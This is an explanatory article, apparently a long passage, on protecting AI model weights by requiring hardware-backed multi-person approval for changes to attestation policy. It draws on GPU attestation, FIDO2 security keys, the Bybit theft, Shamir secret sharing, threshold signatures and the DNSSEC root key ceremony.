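# Extending hardware roots of trust to the people who operate and administer AI infrastructure

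## What does a hardware root of trust prove, and where does it depend on people?

A hardware root of trust is the part of a computer, usually a chip holding a secret key, that must work correctly for every later security check to be reliable. Cloud companies and AI developers use these chips so that one machine can prove to another, over a network, which software it has loaded. One important use in AI is protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model. A developer encrypts the weights and sets up the system so that only a machine running approved software receives the decryption key.

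The proof identifies the software. The people who wrote and approved that software, and the administrator who installed it, judged whether it should have the key. An administrator here is anyone with the technical power to change, run or physically handle the system, including cloud and data-centre staff. Extending a root of trust to people means making their judgements checkable by machine too, so that a server refuses a change ordered by only one administrator.

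### Hashes, signatures and two ways of starting a computer

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing a single bit of the file changes the string completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash, so the hash can be used to identify the file. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this private key signed exactly this message. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or organisation. A valid signature does not show who was holding the key or whether the message is true.

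Computers start in stages. The firmware loads a bootloader, which loads the operating system. Under secure boot, also called verified boot, each stage checks a signature on the next before running it. *Roots of Trust are difficult* (mjg59, 2023), a blog post on firmware security, points out that an attacker may have replaced the firmware that checks the operating system, so the processor has to check the firmware first. Manufacturers generally ship processors with that check switched off, since every system vendor uses its own signing keys. An owner who uses the running system to find out whether the check is on may get a false result, because that system may be compromised.

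Measured boot deals with this by keeping a record. Each stage hashes the next one before starting it and sends the hash, called a measurement, to a separate chip, commonly a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Software cannot overwrite the TPM's registers while the machine runs. To add a measurement $m$ to a register with current value $r$, the chip joins the two and stores their hash, $H(r \,\|\, m)$, so the final value depends on everything loaded and in what order. Malicious code that starts late can add to the record, but it cannot restore the value a clean start would have produced. On request, the chip produces an attestation by signing the register values with a key that never leaves it.

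According to mjg59, a good root of trust records its own verification policy, including the signing key it accepts, before any changeable code runs, and then enforces that policy. If the record left out the key, an attacker could install a processor that verifies everything against the attacker's own key. Based on public documentation in 2023, mjg59 thought Intel's Boot Guard met this standard but found no evidence that AMD's equivalent did.

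### What current AI accelerators can attest

Attesting the main processor is not enough for AI, because the weights end up in the memory of a GPU or another accelerator. Confidential computing covers both the processor and the accelerator. It runs software in hardware-isolated memory that the machine's own administrator is not meant to be able to read. Typically, the software runs inside a virtual machine (a guest computer on a shared host), and the processor encrypts that machine's memory with keys the host never has.

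NVIDIA publishes few details of how its GPUs perform attestation, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out the process for the H100 by intercepting calls in NVIDIA's driver and attestation tools. NVIDIA fuses a unique identity key into each chip at manufacture. At start-up, the GPU combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign the attestation report. The report holds 64 records, each containing the hash of a component. Nearly everything the verifier compares the GPU against comes from NVIDIA. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates ending at NVIDIA's root certificate, queries an NVIDIA service for revoked certificates, and compares the reported hashes with the expected ones in files it downloads, which NVIDIA has signed.

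The H100 generation leaves GPU memory and the direct links between GPUs unencrypted, which matters for large models. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), its successor, Blackwell, encrypts both. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested eight Blackwell B200s with this protection on, combining an Intel attestation of the virtual machine with NVIDIA's attestation of the GPUs. Well-configured inference lost about 1 to 3% of throughput, and eight-GPU training lost 10 to 13%. Asad and Grunseid work for a vendor of such systems, and they assumed the isolation worked and measured only its effect on performance. Still, if the inference figure holds up elsewhere, speed is no longer much of a reason to serve models without this protection. NVIDIA's product page, *Confidential AI Solutions*, advertises the same protection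 for the newer Rubin generation, up to a full rack of GPUs. According to the online magazine dotmagazine (2026), Google anchors the servers for its TPU v5p accelerators in its own security chip, Titan, which identifies the machine and measures its firmware.

### From a measurement to the key for the weights

Suppose an administrator at an AI company wants a new version of the inference software, the program that runs a model for users, to receive the key that decrypts the model's weights. This is a standard case. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's architecture for remote attestation, includes a similar use case, and NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* presents this one as a reference design for AI servers.

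The key sits in a key service, which often relies on a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them. An HSM stops an administrator from copying its keys onto a memory stick. It offers no defence against a bad request that its configuration permits. The exchange then runs roughly like this:

1. The server starts the new version inside a confidential virtual machine, and the hardware measures it.
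2. The key service sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one.
3. The security hardware signs the measurements together with the random number and a public key whose private half exists only inside the virtual machine.
4. The key service checks the signatures and certificates, and then looks for the measurements on a list of approved ones.
5. If it finds them, it encrypts the weights key to that public key and sends it over. Only the virtual machine can open the message, and it decrypts the weights in protected memory.

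Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service that performs the last two steps. A customer writes the expected measurements into a key's policy, and the service permits decryption only when a signed attestation matches them. According to separate AWS documentation, the service encrypts its reply under the public key in the attestation.

In the example, step 4 fails at first because the new version's hash is not on the list. After the administrator adds it, the same server repeats the request and receives the key. If the administrator had instead added the hash of a version with ten extra lines of code that send the weights to an outside address, every signature check and comparison would have had the same result.

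### Where people decide

The chain depends first on the people who write the software. A measurement identifies a build exactly but gives no information about its quality. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, a companion to the reference design, lists threats the design does not protect against, including a malicious software image from the model provider, vulnerable inference code, and an application that logs users' data. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that maintains the TPM standard, argues more generally in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that a software hash means something only when it is tied to something real, such as an audit. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), RAND, an American research institute, calls for code to be specified in advance, audited and signed wherever the theft of a model's weights would be especially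 dangerous.

Someone also has to put the measurement on the approved list. *RFC 9334* splits this work between a supplier of expected hashes, typically a manufacturer, and an owner of the verifier's policy, "typically an administrator". In NVIDIA's scheme, the model provider defines the approved measurements, and a key-release authority maintains the reference values and applies the policy. A single employee can fill one of these roles, and *RFC 9334* allows a single entity to hold several at once.

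Some people can also change the key service's policy, software or HSM configuration. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who can modify the policies or reference values has compromised the whole process, and NVIDIA says its design does not defend against a compromised key-release administrator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that even cloud operators with no access to a running machine may be able to reconfigure security policies through the cloud's administration interfaces. *RFC 9334* describes a partial remedy. Before accepting a new policy, the system that releases the secret may check the policy owner's credentials and may even demand an attestation from the owner. These checks are optional, however, and apply to only one owner.

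A hardware root of trust also depends on the people who hold the vendor's signing keys. NVIDIA signs the GPU's firmware, the certificates and the files of expected hashes, so anyone who controlled all those keys could produce malicious firmware and a matching reference value. Customers have little say in how NVIDIA guards these keys, but they can reduce their exposure by accepting only particular machines and firmware versions.

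Last, some people have physical access to the machine. Gu and colleagues study a threat model that excludes sophisticated physical attacks on the chip, and NVIDIA's design does not cover physical attacks at all. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a verifier might trust only devices on the owner's premises, but that trust then depends on who has a badge for the premises. Anyone who operates the host can also switch it off, which confidential computing does not prevent.

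### Putting the approvers' keys into the check

The remedy is to treat the approved list as something that needs approval of its own. Let $L_t$ be the current list. It contains the approved measurements, the public keys of a set $S_t$ of named people, and a number $k_t$, which should be at least two. A proposed new list $L_{t+1}$ takes effect only if enough of those people have signed it:

$$\#\{\, i \in S_t : \sigma_i \text{ is a valid signature by } i \text{ on } H(L_t)\,\|\,H(L_{t+1}) \,\} \;\geq\; k_t$$

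Each $\sigma_i$ comes from a key held in hardware, such as a security key, a small device that belongs to one person and signs after a touch, PIN or fingerprint. Signers review the change before signing. Every accepted list goes into a record that auditors can read and nobody can rewrite without detection. Signing the old list's hash along with the new one stops anyone from reusing an approval in a situation its signers never saw. Because $S_t$ and $k_t$ are part of the list, removing a signer or lowering the threshold requires the same consent as adding a measurement. The rule has to cover the key service's own software too, or an administrator could install a version that skips the check.

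In the running example, the administrator may still propose the new hash. The key service ignores it until a second named person has signed.

The cryptography cannot establish two parts of this rule. A signature cannot show that the signer read the change or, without help, that the signer is a particular person. *CA-less Mutual Co-Signing of Documents over a Unidirectional Visual Channel* (2026), a preprint on signing documents with attested keys, states that attestation ties a key to genuine hardware, not to an individual. Somebody therefore has to check identities when handing out the devices, which adds another human decision. Attestation can confirm that the device is genuine. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of FIDO, the family of standards behind most security keys. In FIDO, the device checks the fingerprint or PIN, so a server needs evidence about the device before relying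 on it.

The idea of extending hardware roots of trust to people seems to have no founding paper. It combines attestation from trusted computing, the requirement for a second person from banking and the military, review before release from software engineering, and tamper-evident records from the logs that browser makers use to monitor website certificates. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) may be the most similar proposal. It recommends that future AI data centres link their components' attestations with logged access controls and tamper-evident cameras, and make the resulting proofs available to outsiders. An auditor could then establish how a data centre is configured and what it runs. A rule about signatures on the list governs who may change it.

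### Three different threats

People discuss "insider risk" as one problem, but the signing rule helps to very different degrees depending on what has gone wrong.

Stronger login does not stop a malicious insider, such as an administrator who knowingly proposes a software version that leaks the model weights, because this person has a genuine security key and knows the PIN. The only obstacle is the need for another person's signature, which forces the insider to deceive or recruit a colleague. Coercion is harder to defend against. The Trusted Computing Group considers a state that compels a cloud provider to deploy compromised builds, in which case every signer in the company may be under the same order. A public log would not prevent the deployment, but it would make it hard to hide.

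Hardware-held keys help a great deal when an attacker has stolen an honest employee's account, even without a second person's approval. The attacker has a password or a session that the employee left open, but is probably far away and cannot touch the device that holds the key. The weak spot is the employee's own computer, where malicious software could display a harmless change and submit a different one for signature. An honest employee may also help the defenders by noticing a log entry for an approval they never gave.

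Identity checks don't catch honest mistakes, because the right person, holding the right device, can approve a version with a serious flaw. The Trusted Computing Group notes that one bad software push can make an entire fleet unsafe at once, however trustworthy the hardware. A second signature helps in such a case only if the second signer examines or tests the change. Somebody can also delete a good measurement from the list by mistake, which stops healthy servers from receiving the key. A rule that slows the approval of bad changes will slow that repair as well.

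## How can a machine check who approved an action, and what they approved?

The signing rule counts signatures from named people, so the key service must identify whose key made each signature and which change it covers. Most of the equipment already exists, because many employees log in to websites with security keys. The current FIDO standard, FIDO2, has two parts. *Web Authentication* (2026), from W3C, the web's main standards body, defines WebAuthn, the exchange between a website and a browser. The other part, CTAP, is a protocol that carries messages between the browser and the security key.

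### Enrolling a key and signing with it

The owner first enrols the device with a website. The website's server sends the browser a challenge (a fresh random number), the account name and the server's domain. The owner touches the device, which generates a new key pair for that domain alone and returns the public key. The server stores the public key with the account. The private key stays in the device, and even the owner never sees it.

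A login or an approval then takes five steps:

1. The server sends a new challenge.
2. The browser writes a short record containing the challenge and the site's origin (the web address it is actually connected to), and hashes the record.
3. The browser passes the hash and the domain to the device, which looks for a key pair it made for that domain.
4. The person touches the device and, if the server requires it, enters a PIN or presents a fingerprint.
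5. The device signs, and the server checks the result against the stored public key.

If $C$ is the browser's record and $A$ is the data the device adds, the signature is

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}\big(A \,\|\, H(C)\big)$$

$A$ contains a hash of the domain, a counter and a set of one-bit flags. The server checks that the challenge matches the one it sent, to detect a replayed response, and that the origin matches its own address, to detect a fake website. On a look-alike site, the attempt usually fails before these checks, even if the person does not notice the fake, because the browser reports the look-alike's domain and the device has no key pair for it.

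This protection depends on the browser. *A Security and Usability Analysis of Local Attacks Against FIDO2* (2023) explains that the browser reports the site's address to the device. Malicious software that controls the browser can therefore report any address.

Two of the flags record what the person did. The user-presence flag means somebody touched the device. The user-verification flag means the device also checked a PIN, fingerprint or similar, and the server learns only that the check succeeded. By default, WebAuthn requests verification where possible but does not require it, so an approval service has to make it mandatory and reject any response without that flag set. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, require a device to lock after at most ten wrong PINs in a row, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen device.

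Another flag shows whether the private key may be copied to other devices, as with passkeys that sync through a cloud account. NIST does not accept copyable keys at the highest of its three levels of login assurance. Approvers' keys should meet the same standard, since a thief who takes over the cloud account might otherwise get a copy without touching the original device.

At enrolment, the device can also attest to its model. According to *How many FIDO protocols are needed?* (2021), all devices of one model share an attestation key in the basic form of attestation, so the server can identify the model but not the individual device. A weaker form, in which the new key signs its own attestation, gives no cryptographic proof of the device's security. A company that hands out one model of security key can use the basic form to reject a software imitation.

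So far, the exchange proves a login. To turn it into an approval, the key service can compute the challenge from the proposed change. With $n$ a fresh random number and $L_t$ and $L_{t+1}$ the current and proposed lists of approved software,

$$c = H\big(n \,\|\, H(L_t) \,\|\, H(L_{t+1})\big)$$

A valid response then covers only this change. An auditor who has the random number, both lists and the signed response can repeat the check years later. The service should ask for such a response at every approval, even if the person is already logged in. NIST warns that access tokens, which let software act for a user after login, can remain valid long after the user has left. It forbids services from treating a token alone as evidence that the user is present.

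### What each login method stops

Companies also identify staff with passwords, codes sent by email or shown in an app, and smart cards. The table compares how well these methods resist three attacks.

| Method | Reuse of an intercepted login | Fake website that relays the login | Use by malicious software while the owner does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped once stolen |
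| Emailed code | Stopped if the code works only once | Not stopped | Not stopped if the software can read the mailbox |
| App code | Stopped, since each code works only once | Not stopped | Stopped if the app is on a separate device |
| Smart card | Stopped | Stopped | Not stopped if the card stays in the reader and the computer remembers the PIN |
| Security key | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped, if each signature needs a touch |

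Typed codes don't protect against fake websites because nothing ties a code to the connection on which the person types it, so an impostor can pass it on to the real site within seconds. NIST bars email as a channel for login codes, partly because an attacker may need only a password to read the mailbox. It has also stopped accepting phone prompts that only ask the user to compare two numbers and press "approve". Attackers sent these prompts repeatedly until some people approved one to make them stop.

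Smart cards protect logins slightly better than security keys against an attacker who tricks a certificate authority into issuing a certificate for the site's real name. US government cards resist this attack because they sign details of the particular encrypted connection, whereas WebAuthn, the standard that security keys use, ties the login only to the site's name. For approvals, the touch that security keys require probably matters more than this difference, because the attacker is more likely to be malicious software on an administrator's own computer.

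None of the methods stops such software from swapping the action while the person is approving something.

### Signed, present, understood

A valid approval is better evidence that a particular key signed than that a particular person was present, and it is weaker evidence still that the person understood the action. People often treat it as proof of all three.

A valid signature is evidence that a particular private key signed the approval. To forge one, an attacker would have to extract the key from its tamper-resistant hardware or break the mathematics of the signature scheme.

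Hardware alone can't show which employee approved an action. A touch shows that somebody was present, and a PIN shows that the person knew the PIN. W3C notes that repeated verification indicates the same user each time without identifying that user, and that "the same user" may be several people who share a PIN or have all enrolled fingerprints on one device. The link to a particular employee comes from whoever enrolled the device.

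No current hardware measures understanding. W3C defines consent broadly enough to include reading and understanding the prompt, and says that designers often use a touch or similar gesture to indicate it. But the server receives a bit indicating that somebody touched the device. Hardware can at best ensure that the person was shown the right text, and an ordinary security key cannot do even that because it has no screen. The browser or operating system displays the prompt instead, so the approver reads about the action on a machine that an attacker may control. Phones have screens, but in W3C's example login they show the account and the website without showing the action.

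### Who can create an approver?

The server trusts whatever public key it has on file. Someone registered that key, and someone can usually replace it when an employee loses their security key.

Criminals exploit this. FBI and CISA's advisory *Scattered Spider* (2023), updated with foreign partners in July 2025, describes a group that phones company help desks. The callers first learn what the help desk requires to reset a password. In further calls, they collect those details about a chosen employee. Then they pose as that employee and persuade the help desk to reset the password and move the second login factor to a device they control. Once inside, they register more of their own login devices to keep their access.

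After such a call, the server still works as designed. It sends a challenge, and the attacker's genuine security key signs it. If the stolen account belongs to the second approver in the running example, the attacker becomes the reviewer of the administrator's proposed hash. The advisory recommends phishing-resistant login, which blocks some of the group's other tricks, such as talking employees into reading out a code. Phishing-resistant login cannot help if a telephone call is enough to enrol a new key.

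Official rules for account recovery can be looser than those for login. For most accounts at its highest login level, NIST permits recovery with two codes obtained in different ways, one of which may arrive by email. But if the owner gave a biometric sample in person as part of NIST's strictest identity check, they must match that sample again to recover the account. Anyone who can help release model weights should have to meet this stricter requirement.

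Enrolling devices in person makes remote impersonation much harder. A member of staff checks the employee's identity documents, hands over the device and watches the employee enrol it, while the server records the device's attestation. In an example in W3C's standard, the employer instead posts a preconfigured key to the employee and sends a temporary PIN separately. This is more convenient, but anyone who obtains both can pose as the employee. A face-to-face check still depends on the person doing it, who may be careless or corrupt, so a second witness is worthwhile when enrolling the few people who can approve software.

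Approvers need recovery less often if each has a second key. NIST recommends at least two separate means of login for this reason. The approver enrols both keys on the same day and locks one away. If the first goes missing, the approver can use the spare to authorise its removal without calling the help desk. The drawback is a second device that somebody could steal.

An approver who loses both keys cannot replace them alone, because the signing rule requires as many signatures to replace an approver's key as to add a software version. If the key service takes approvers' public keys from the signed list, a help desk that controls the company's login system cannot create an approver. The help desk could do so if the key service instead relied on the login system to identify callers.

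This arrangement, known as multi-party recovery, needs more approvers than the threshold requires. With two approvers and a threshold of two, the list can never be changed again if either person loses their key. The other approvers should also meet the person before they sign, because otherwise a persuasive caller only has to fool two people instead of one. NIST requires services to notify the account holder of any recovery or new login device, and to send the new-device notice through a separate channel. A waiting period before the new key takes effect would give the real owner time to object.

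### The Bybit theft of February 2025

On 21 February 2025, attackers emptied a wallet belonging to Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, even though enrolment was sound and several approvers held their own hardware keys. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) puts the loss at more than 1.4 billion US dollars, including 401,347 ether, and calls it the largest cryptocurrency theft ever recorded. *RiskTagger* (2025) values the ether at about 1.07 billion dollars and three related tokens at about 330 million.

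Five days later, the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) formally attributed the theft to North Korea and called the activity "TraderTraitor". Security researchers generally call the attackers the Lazarus Group.

Bybit kept the funds in a cold wallet, whose signing keys stay offline. The wallet was a small program on the blockchain that released money only with three signatures. According to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM, Bybit signed with a Ledger, a common make of hardware wallet. A hardware wallet does for cryptocurrency roughly what a security key does for logins. The signers prepared and reviewed transactions on a web page run by another company, Safe.

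The attackers tampered with the web page by compromising a Safe developer's computer and using it to insert their own code, according to an interim investigation by the security firm Sygnia, reported in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). Sygnia found no break-in at Bybit itself, according to DL News. *RiskTagger* dates the tampering to 19 February, two days before the theft. The code then stayed inactive until a routine transfer from the cold wallet to one that Bybit used more often.

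Rivas and colleagues worked out the deception from the altered code. The page behaved normally for everyone except Bybit's signers. When one of them was about to sign, the code saved a copy of the intended transfer and sent a different transaction to the signing device. After the device signed, the code restored the saved copy, so the next signer would again have seen the expected transfer.

The substituted transaction made the wallet run the attackers' short program with full access to the wallet's storage. The program's only function was named "transfer", but it moved no money. It overwrote the storage entry that held the location of the wallet's code, and from then on the wallet ran code the attackers had written. The attackers could submit the signed transaction themselves because the wallet checked the signatures but not who submitted the transaction.

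Every signature in the Bybit hack was valid, and the authorised signers were present and used genuine devices. But as Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) points out, they all relied on the same compromised interface. All three approvals depended on that one source of information about what was being approved, so adding more signers who used the same interface would hardly have helped.

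There is some disagreement about whether the signers could have noticed the substitution. An expert quoted by Communications of the ACM said the signers approved the transaction without checking the full details on the hardware device. Rivas and colleagues believe a careful review might have prevented the theft, because one field, the type of operation, contained a 1 where an ordinary transfer has a 0. But when they compared the signing requests for the original and substitute transactions in MetaMask, a browser wallet, the differences were slight and the underlying data was unreadable, which makes the two easy to confuse. In January, Bybit had also approved a legitimate transaction with a 1 in that field.

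According to Ledger, the signer could not see the change on the device. The company promotes a readable alternative, so it has a commercial reason to blame unreadable transactions, but the reconstruction by Rivas and colleagues gives its account some support. A safeguard that depends on three people spotting a single digit is weak, even if they are careful. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) puts more of the responsibility on the organisation, which had no adequate independent check of transactions before approval and no live monitoring for unusual signing behaviour.

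The same attack would work against the running example. A compromised review page shows the second approver a harmless change but submits a list containing the hash of the version that leaks the weights. The key service correctly computes a challenge for that list. The approver then touches the security key, which completes the second approval and meets the threshold.

### Showing approvers what they sign

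The first remedy is a screen on the signing device itself. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) argues that if the signing software runs on the user's computer, or the device has no display, an attacker who controls the computer can show the user legitimate details while the device signs something else. A device with its own display can show what it is about to sign. The user can then refuse if the two screens disagree, but has to compare them every time.

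A trusted display works best when the action can be described briefly. European payment rules require the code that authorises a payment to be specific to the amount and payee, and to become invalid if either changes. A bank customer can easily check an amount and a name. The hash of a software version is typically 64 or 96 hexadecimal digits. An approver can compare it with another copy but cannot learn anything about the software by reading it, so the display also needs a readable summary.

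Ethereum developers have made the most visible attempt to standardise plain-language explanations of what a signer is approving. In *Clear Signing*, Bruikman (2026) announced an open standard that aims to end "blind signing", the approval of data the signer cannot read, and cited Bybit as an example. In the process that Unchained's *Ethereum Foundation Launches Clear Signing Standard to End Blind Signing Exploits* describes, anyone may submit a file that explains a type of transaction in plain language. Independent reviewers attest that the explanation is accurate, and each wallet decides whose attestations to trust. According to Ledger's *Clear Signing*, the transaction does not change, and the signing device verifies the added explanation before showing it.

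The summary creates a smaller problem than the one it solves, because signers must now trust the people who write and check the descriptions. A false description would mislead every signer who reads it, so attackers have a reason to target those people. Four Pillars, a cryptocurrency research firm, lists this shift of trust among the open questions, along with attacks that the standard cannot prevent and incomplete coverage, since a wallet can explain only the transactions that somebody has described.

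Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler approach of limiting what signers can approve. Bybit normally needed its cold wallet for transfers. A wallet program that could do nothing else would have shown a readable amount and recipient, with no function for running someone else's code. A key service could likewise accept only a few kinds of change, such as "add this version" or "remove this version", and require a stricter procedure for changing the approvers or the threshold.

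The remaining remedy is to recompute the action independently. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) proposes signers that each decode the exact bytes awaiting signature and work out their effects, without relying on what a web page displays. In the running example, the second approver would use a separate computer to fetch the raw proposal, hash the new list and see which entries differ from the current one. The approver would then compare that hash with the one on the signing device. The separate computer must get its software from a different place than the review page does, or one intrusion could corrupt both.

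Machines can do part of this work before anyone sees a request. Rivas and colleagues suggest an internal service that checks transactions against fixed policies. Such a service might have blocked the unusual operation at Bybit. After the theft, Safe changed its servers to reject any proposal whose hash and signature do not match its contents, and the three researchers confirmed that the check works. It would have caught the mismatch that the attackers created when they restored the original transfer, but they could have avoided that mismatch by submitting the substitute openly and altering only what the page displayed.

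Current products provide these remedies unevenly. Some hardware wallets have a trusted display and can show structured data, and those that support Clear Signing can show a readable explanation of a transaction if someone has written a description for it. Ordinary security keys prove that someone touched the key and perhaps entered a PIN. None of these products shows an approver in plain words which software is about to receive the key to a model's weights. An AI company would have to build that display itself, and someone would have to vouch that the hash on it belongs to the version named beside it.

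## How can an action be made to need several people?

In the running example, a second approver adds no protection if the administrator can switch off the program that counts signatures. The strength of multi-party approval, which security standards often call dual authorization, therefore depends on which system counts the signatures and who controls it.

Most rules that require several people take the form "k of n", meaning that any k members of a group of n may act together. Those k people form a quorum. There are four main ways to enforce such a rule. An approval workflow is a program on a server that holds a request until k people have approved it. An HSM can be set to use its key only after k people have inserted their smart cards. Secret sharing splits a key into pieces so that any k of them can rebuild it. A threshold signature lets k people sign with their pieces without rebuilding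 the key.

| Method | Where the rule takes effect | Does the whole key exist in one place? | Who could switch the rule off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval workflow | In the server's program and settings | Yes, in the server or in a device that obeys it | Whoever administers the server, alone |
| HSM with several smart cards | Inside the HSM | Yes, inside the HSM | Enough cardholders together, or whoever can install new HSM firmware |
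| Secret sharing | In the mathematics, until the pieces come together | Only while a machine creates or rebuilds it | Whoever controls that machine |
| Threshold signature | In the mathematics, at every signature | Never, if the holders create it jointly | Enough holders together, or whoever can change the public key that the verifier accepts |

### Counting approvals on a server or in an HSM

An approval workflow is the easiest of the four to build and the easiest to get around. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026), a vendor's preprint, describes the version that some cryptocurrency custodians use. A rule engine checks each approver's signature on a transaction and, once enough approvers have signed, signs the transaction with a master key. This arrangement relies on "trusted policy code that counts approvals".

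An administrator who runs that server could change the required number from two to one, or mark the request as approved in the database. They might also use the server's credentials to send the change straight to the key service. If approvers sign with security keys, an auditor can later see that a signature is missing, but by then the model weights may be gone.

With an HSM, the count happens in a device that the server's administrator does not control, so changing a setting on the attached computer does not affect the count. Each cardholder inserts a smart card, and the HSM's firmware does not use the key until it has read k of them. But the HSM has no way to identify who holds the cards, so a thief with k cards passes the check. In a basic set-up, once the cardholders activate the HSM, it signs whatever the attached computer sends it, so they have to stay in the room and watch until someone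 deactivates it.

### Splitting a secret with Shamir's scheme

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method of secret sharing in 1979. It uses the fact that two points determine a straight line and three points determine a parabola. For a threshold of three, the person setting up the scheme chooses a random parabola whose value at zero is the secret. Each holder receives one other point on the curve.

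A small example shows the whole method. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The secret is 5, and the random coefficients are 3 and 2:

$$f(x) = 5 + 3x + 2x^2 \pmod{17}$$

The first holder gets $f(1) = 10$. The second gets 2, the remainder when $f(2) = 19$ is divided by 17, and the third gets 15, the remainder when $f(3) = 32$ is divided by 17.

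To recover the secret, the holders multiply each share by a number called a Lagrange weight and add the results. The weights depend only on the positions 1, 2 and 3, so anyone can calculate them:

$$\lambda_1 = \frac{(0-2)(0-3)}{(1-2)(1-3)} = 3, \qquad \lambda_2 = \frac{(0-1)(0-3)}{(2-1)(2-3)} = -3, \qquad \lambda_3 = \frac{(0-1)(0-2)}{(3-1)(3-2)} = 1$$

$$3 \cdot 10 - 3 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 15 = 39 \equiv 5 \pmod{17}$$

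If the first two holders try to recover the secret without the third, they can work out only that it equals $24 + f(3)$, or $7 + f(3)$ modulo 17. The missing share could be any number from 0 to 16, and each value gives a different secret. For each possible secret, exactly one curve with that secret passes through both of their points, and all these curves were equally likely to be chosen. The two holders can therefore do no better than someone guessing without any shares, however much computing power they have.

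A programming mistake can easily break the guarantee. If the secret were 1, the only curve matching the two holders' shares would be $1 + 9x$, which has no $x^2$ term. If the program never allowed the last coefficient to be zero, the two holders could rule out 1. Real systems use a far larger modulus than 17. Porechna's is about $2^{256}$, which makes guessing the secret hopeless.

A holder can also cheat by handing in a false share. If the second holder reports 3 instead of 2, the sum comes to 36, which leaves 2, and no one can tell from the numbers that the answer is wrong. Porechna's design records a hash-based commitment to each share during set-up, so a verifier can detect a false one.

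An attacker might also steal shares over a long period, copying one this year and two more next year. The holders can defend against this by refreshing their shares. They jointly create shares of zero, for instance from the curve $x + x^2$, and each holder adds the new share to the old one. The shares 10, 2 and 15 become 12, 8 and 10. These still give the secret 5, because $3 \cdot 12 - 3 \cdot 8 + 10 = 22$, which is 5 modulo 17, but an old share no longer works with the new ones.

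The main weakness of secret sharing is that someone has to rebuild the whole key on one machine to use it. Whoever controls that machine can keep a copy and never need the people who hold the shares again. The machine that first splits the key poses the same risk.

Secret sharing is also impractical for everyday use of a weights key. The key service needs the key whenever a server restarts, possibly in the middle of the night, and nobody wants to gather three people each time. Secret sharing suits the backup copy of the key, which the company hopes never to use.

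### Signing without rebuilding the key

Threshold signatures remove the moment of rebuilding. They work because some signature formulas consist mostly of multiplication and addition, which the holders can carry out separately on their own shares. In a Schnorr signature, a widely used type, the main part is

$$s = r + c \cdot x$$

where $x$ is the private key, $r$ is a fresh random number and $c$ is a hash that covers the message. The holders already have shares $x_i$ of the key. For each signature, they also create shares $r_i$ of a random number that none of them knows. Each holder then calculates $s_i = r_i + c \cdot x_i$ and sends in only that result. Anyone can combine the results with the Lagrange weights.

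Using the earlier toy numbers, let the private key be 5, with shares 10, 2 and 15. Let $r$ be 4, shared through the curve $4 + x + x^2$, which gives 6, 10 and 16, and let $c$ be 2. The holders send in 9, 14 and 12. The weighted sum is $3 \cdot 9 - 3 \cdot 14 + 12 = -3$, which is 14 modulo 17. A single signer with the whole key would have calculated the same result, $4 + 2 \cdot 5 = 14$, but the three holders produced it without any machine ever holding the whole key.

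Practical schemes add protection against holders who send false results. The holders must never use the same $r$ twice, because two results from one holder with the same $r_i$ and different values of $c$ reveal that holder's share of the key.

The key doesn't have to exist in one place at the start, either. Each holder can choose a random number, split it with Shamir's scheme and send one share to every holder. Each holder then adds up the shares they received. The private key is the sum of all the random numbers, and nobody ever calculates it. Porechna uses this procedure to set up her own scheme.

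Threshold signatures have two disadvantages for approving software. A finished signature usually looks like one person's and does not show which holders took part, which an auditor wants to know. Threshold signatures are also hard to combine with some of the signature schemes meant to withstand future quantum computers. According to Porechna, threshold versions of hash-based signatures are too inefficient to be practical, and those of lattice-based signatures, the other main family, are still being researched. She also notes that a US executive order of June 2026 requires high-value federal systems to adopt quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031.

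In her alternative, each approver signs in the ordinary way and also contributes to a one-time code calculated from Shamir shares. A thief who stole enough approvers' signing keys but not their shares could not produce the code. But standard HSM firmware protects only the signing keys, so the shares have to be kept in other software or on a device with custom firmware. That makes the extra protection less certain if an attacker takes over the approvers' computers.

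For the approved list in the running example, separate signatures are probably the better choice. The key service can check any number of them, and the signatures record who agreed. Threshold signatures make more sense where the verifier accepts only one public key and is hard to change. A chip vendor could use them to divide its firmware signing key among several employees without altering the chips it has already sold.

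### The ceremony for the internet's root key

A well-documented quorum guards a key at the top of the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates internet names into addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures to DNS answers. The keys at each level authenticate those at the level below, starting from a single root key, the Key Signing Key. Anyone who copied that key could make forged answers look genuine to the software that checks them.

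IANA, the arm of ICANN that operates this key, keeps it in HSMs in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. ICANN's audit report says that ceremonies typically take place four times a year and that the equipment is switched off and stored in secure containers between them. For most of the year, therefore, an attacker cannot reach the equipment over a network.

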